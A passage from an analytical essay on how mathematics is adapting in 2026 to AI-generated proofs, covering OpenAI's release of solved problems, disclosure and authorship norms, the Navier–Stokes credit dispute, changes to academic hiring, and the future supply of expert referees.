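| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Incomplete citations, and a promise to improve future papers |
| Pay for the work of understanding, and let independent nonprofits distribute the money | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

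The two sides disagree mainly over the first row. OpenAI argues that it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists, and says it is working to release the model. AGMAI gave its advice on how to publish only because companies were running such tests anyway. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group opposed to the release, accuses OpenAI in *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) of borrowing legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its main request. The accusation is partly fair, since OpenAI's announcement cites AGMAI's advice without mentioning that request. Still, by giving the denominator of 4,000, OpenAI disclosed more than it did in August, and anyone can use the figure. Leaving out the prompts is harder to excuse, since publishing them takes almost no work.

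Huiberts thinks mathematicians need no new category for the manuscripts, because by the usual standards they are ordinary bad work. The attribution is poor, and OpenAI has "salami-sliced" 372 results over 719 files. Academics use that term for stretching one piece of research over several papers. A journal would send such a submission back for revision, and a conference would reject it. Applying the usual standards has the practical advantage of making whoever produced a bad write-up responsible for fixing it, rather than leaving the author's job to unpaid volunteers.

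The funding arrangement closest to AGMAI's wishes is a $15 million programme that the Simons Foundation launched on 15 October. The foundation runs an open call for proposals, and Anthropic and OpenAI contribute cash, tools and computing. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 031* that the companies supplying the tools are therefore also helping to pay for the community's discussion of how to use them.

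### Rules on disclosure

Publishers set their basic rules on AI before models could do research mathematics. In January 2023 arXiv, where mathematicians post preprints, announced that an AI program cannot be an author. Under its policy, everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however they produced it, and authors should report significant use of AI tools. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, took much the same position in February.

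These rules leave authors to decide what to report. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed statements, and that academics should treat them as part of the research. Kretschmer includes such a statement in his own essay. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples, search for legal precedents, recall words when he could remember only their definitions, and help with the bibliography, and he wrote all the text himself. A referee would learn much more from a statement like this than from "we used AI tools". For example, if it disclosed that a model found the key lemma, the referee would know to check that lemma and its citations most carefully.

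More authors now disclose their use of AI. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

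Some of this growth must come from greater use and some from greater willingness to admit it, and the counts cannot separate the two. They also miss authors who used a model without disclosing it. De Bie (2026) describes in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* how he checked by hand every new submission in two fields over five days in September, recorded whether it had an AI statement, and set out to write politely to authors about their duty to report their methods. A journal has more power than he does to enforce that duty, because it can require a statement and refuse papers without one.

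### Who signs the paper

There are three main practices for crediting AI-written proofs. The first, set out in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, is to reserve authorship for people. The declaration began as a community initiative, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it. When it appeared in June, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) described its aim as keeping AI from overpowering humans in mathematics. OpenAI instead signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author.

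The disagreement persists because a name on a paper both credits someone with the ideas and identifies who is responsible for mistakes. When one person had the ideas and wrote them down, that person received the credit and took the responsibility.

If only people may sign a paper, readers always have somebody to ask about it. But if nobody understands the proof, either no one can sign it or someone signs an argument they could not defend, which AGMAI says breaks one of the most important norms in mathematics. A company can take limited responsibility, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its three faulty papers within a day, but it cannot explain a lemma unless one of its employees has learned the proof. Listing the model as an author honestly records where the argument came from, but Claude will not notice a gap in a lemma next year and post a correction unless somebody asks it to.

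Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, suggests that papers state who did the investigation, analysis, validation, writing and editing, as is done in the laboratory sciences. Where these roles are not distinct, the authors together should understand the paper in detail and answer for its claims, regardless of what Lean or another model has checked. This seems the best of the proposals, because mathematicians could truthfully report that a model found the argument, a named mathematician verified it and another wrote the exposition, without having to decide whether the model is an author in the full sense.

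### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The year's most bitter argument over credit is about where an idea came from, and a list of roles would not have prevented it. De Toffoli and Duede describe how the debate began when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) gives both accounts. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says that his prompts could not have influenced its model.

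As reported, the two accounts do not quite contradict each other. People at OpenAI could have heard which approach looked promising without seeing any of the work. On a hard problem that knowledge is very valuable, because a team can then direct 10,000 agents at that approach. Readers cannot tell from the published proof whether OpenAI had heard of the approach or found it independently, because the proof would look the same either way.

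Dated records would be better evidence. AGMAI asks companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem they solve, and to publish the prompts. If OpenAI's first prompts did not include the method, its account would be much stronger. The group also asks companies to cite the papers that introduced an idea, even if the model found it independently, but this does not help someone who has not yet written the paper. Mathematicians have traditionally credited unwritten ideas by thanking each other for conversations, which depends on people being willing to talk. Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof gives them undisputed credit for a theorem OpenAI did not have, but it does not settle the question about September.

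The dispute may make mathematicians more secretive. Someone with a good approach to a famous problem now has a reason not to mention it at a conference, or type it into a company's chatbot, until the proof is finished.

### Rewarding more than theorems

David Bessis, a French mathematician and writer, argues that a system which rewards theorems alone no longer works. For example, hiring committees have usually taken a line such as "proved a conjecture from 1987" as evidence that the candidate knows the field, has ideas and will have more. If a candidate can get the same theorem from a model in an afternoon, it is no longer good evidence of any of these things.

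The Harvard report accepts this and tries to say what departments should do. It advises them to move away from giving most of the credit to the first proof, particularly where AI tools could have produced the argument with little work. They should also count:

- turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics;
- good questions, conjectures and new directions;
- formalisation, and the upkeep of shared libraries and projects;
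- independent proofs and meaningful partial progress, even if an AI result has since overlapped with them.

The last item matters most to people early in their careers. A doctoral student may have spent three years on one of the 372 problems. Their work would have gone from a promising thesis on 5 October to a partial result on a solved problem the next day, even though they knew as much mathematics as before.

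The report also suggests new application documents, such as explanatory videos and statements about communication. It suggests that departments could accept research statements without future plans, presumably because no one can predict which problems will still be open.

There are good objections to these proposals. Theorems are comparatively easy to judge, since people mostly agree on whether a problem was open and whether someone has solved it. Committees would find it harder to compare two expositions or two conjectures. Models can write those as well, so a department that started giving credit for surveys would soon receive many more of them. Goodhart's law applies to any new measure as much as to the old one. The Harvard report acknowledges that its changes may mean more work for faculty, who already have a queue of papers to referee.

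Proving a hard theorem also remains impressive if no model can do it. OpenAI's model returned no result for about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems it tried, and a person who solved one of those would show unusual ability. But a committee would need to know which problems the models couldn't solve that year, and the list changes every few months.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford admits that he also fears for mathematicians' jobs, but thinks many recent statements confuse that fear with the purpose of research. He argues that research should aim to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discovery, and that mathematicians should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. His argument is a fair warning against playing down a theorem because a machine proved it. It does not justify keeping the old hiring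 system, since a department can welcome the theorem and still want to know what the candidate understands.

Live explanation is probably the hardest evidence to fake. Tao proposed testing authors by whether they can give a clear talk to experts, and the same test would work for job candidates if the audience asked enough questions. Departments already invite candidates to speak, so they would mainly have to give the talks more weight.

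### Who will be able to referee in twenty years

The June referees noticed the theorem falsely attributed to Larry Guth because they knew his work from years of reading papers in the field and trying to prove things themselves. If models take over the problems students used to learn on, fewer people may have this knowledge later. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes a warning that without adaptation "there's just no more math in 50 years".

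A shortage would develop slowly. Suppose that experts referee for 30 years after they finish training, that their ages are evenly spread, and that the number of new experts halves from now on. After t years, up to 30, the pool is

1 − t/60

of its present size. It would still be at 92% after five years and 83% after ten, and would fall to half only after thirty. In practice it would start later still, because students already in training will finish. By the time editors noticed that nobody was available in some field, it would take a decade to train replacements.

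The Harvard report recommends that universities and funders prioritize students and early-career mathematicians, and preserve ways of contributing that do not depend on AI. In October, a group of researchers in symplectic geometry published advice for doctoral students and their supervisors. According to Torres, its main principle is that researchers must decide for themselves which questions matter and verify every AI-generated result they use. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, was more optimistic in an October talk titled *There's never been a better time to go into math*, though he also considered what happens if AI becomes capable of most mathematical work.

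Checking AI papers could provide some of the training that writing proofs used to. A student who finds the missing references in one of OpenAI's manuscripts, rewrites a vague paragraph and works out an example will learn a good deal, and the volunteers at *oai-math-revised* invite students to do this. Students probably also need to attempt some of the proofs before reading them, because it is hard to recognise the difficult step in an argument without having been stuck on it.

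An experienced mathematician has to read the student's report and point out what it missed. Supervisors could give that job to a model, but different models tend to overlook the same errors, and students who learned only from models might well overlook them too.
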